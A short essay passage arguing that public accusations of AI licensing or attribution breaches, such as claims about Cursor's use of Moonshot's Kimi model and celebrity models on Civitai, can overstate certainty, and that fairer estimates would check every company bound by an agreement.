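Accusations can make breaches look more certain than they are. People accused Cursor of hiding its use of Moonshot's Kimi model before Moonshot explained that the two companies had an agreement. Many of the celebrity models on Civitai turned out to comply with the wording of the site's rules. Accusations usually spread faster than such corrections, especially when the correction depends on a contract that only the companies involved have read.

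A fairer estimate would start with a list of companies that have obligations to a model's owner and check all of them, including those nobody has complained about. Moonshot could check whether companies credit it this way, since it knows which ones have signed agreements and can look at their products. Stability AI couldn't check for harassment this way because it has no list of the people who downloaded its models.
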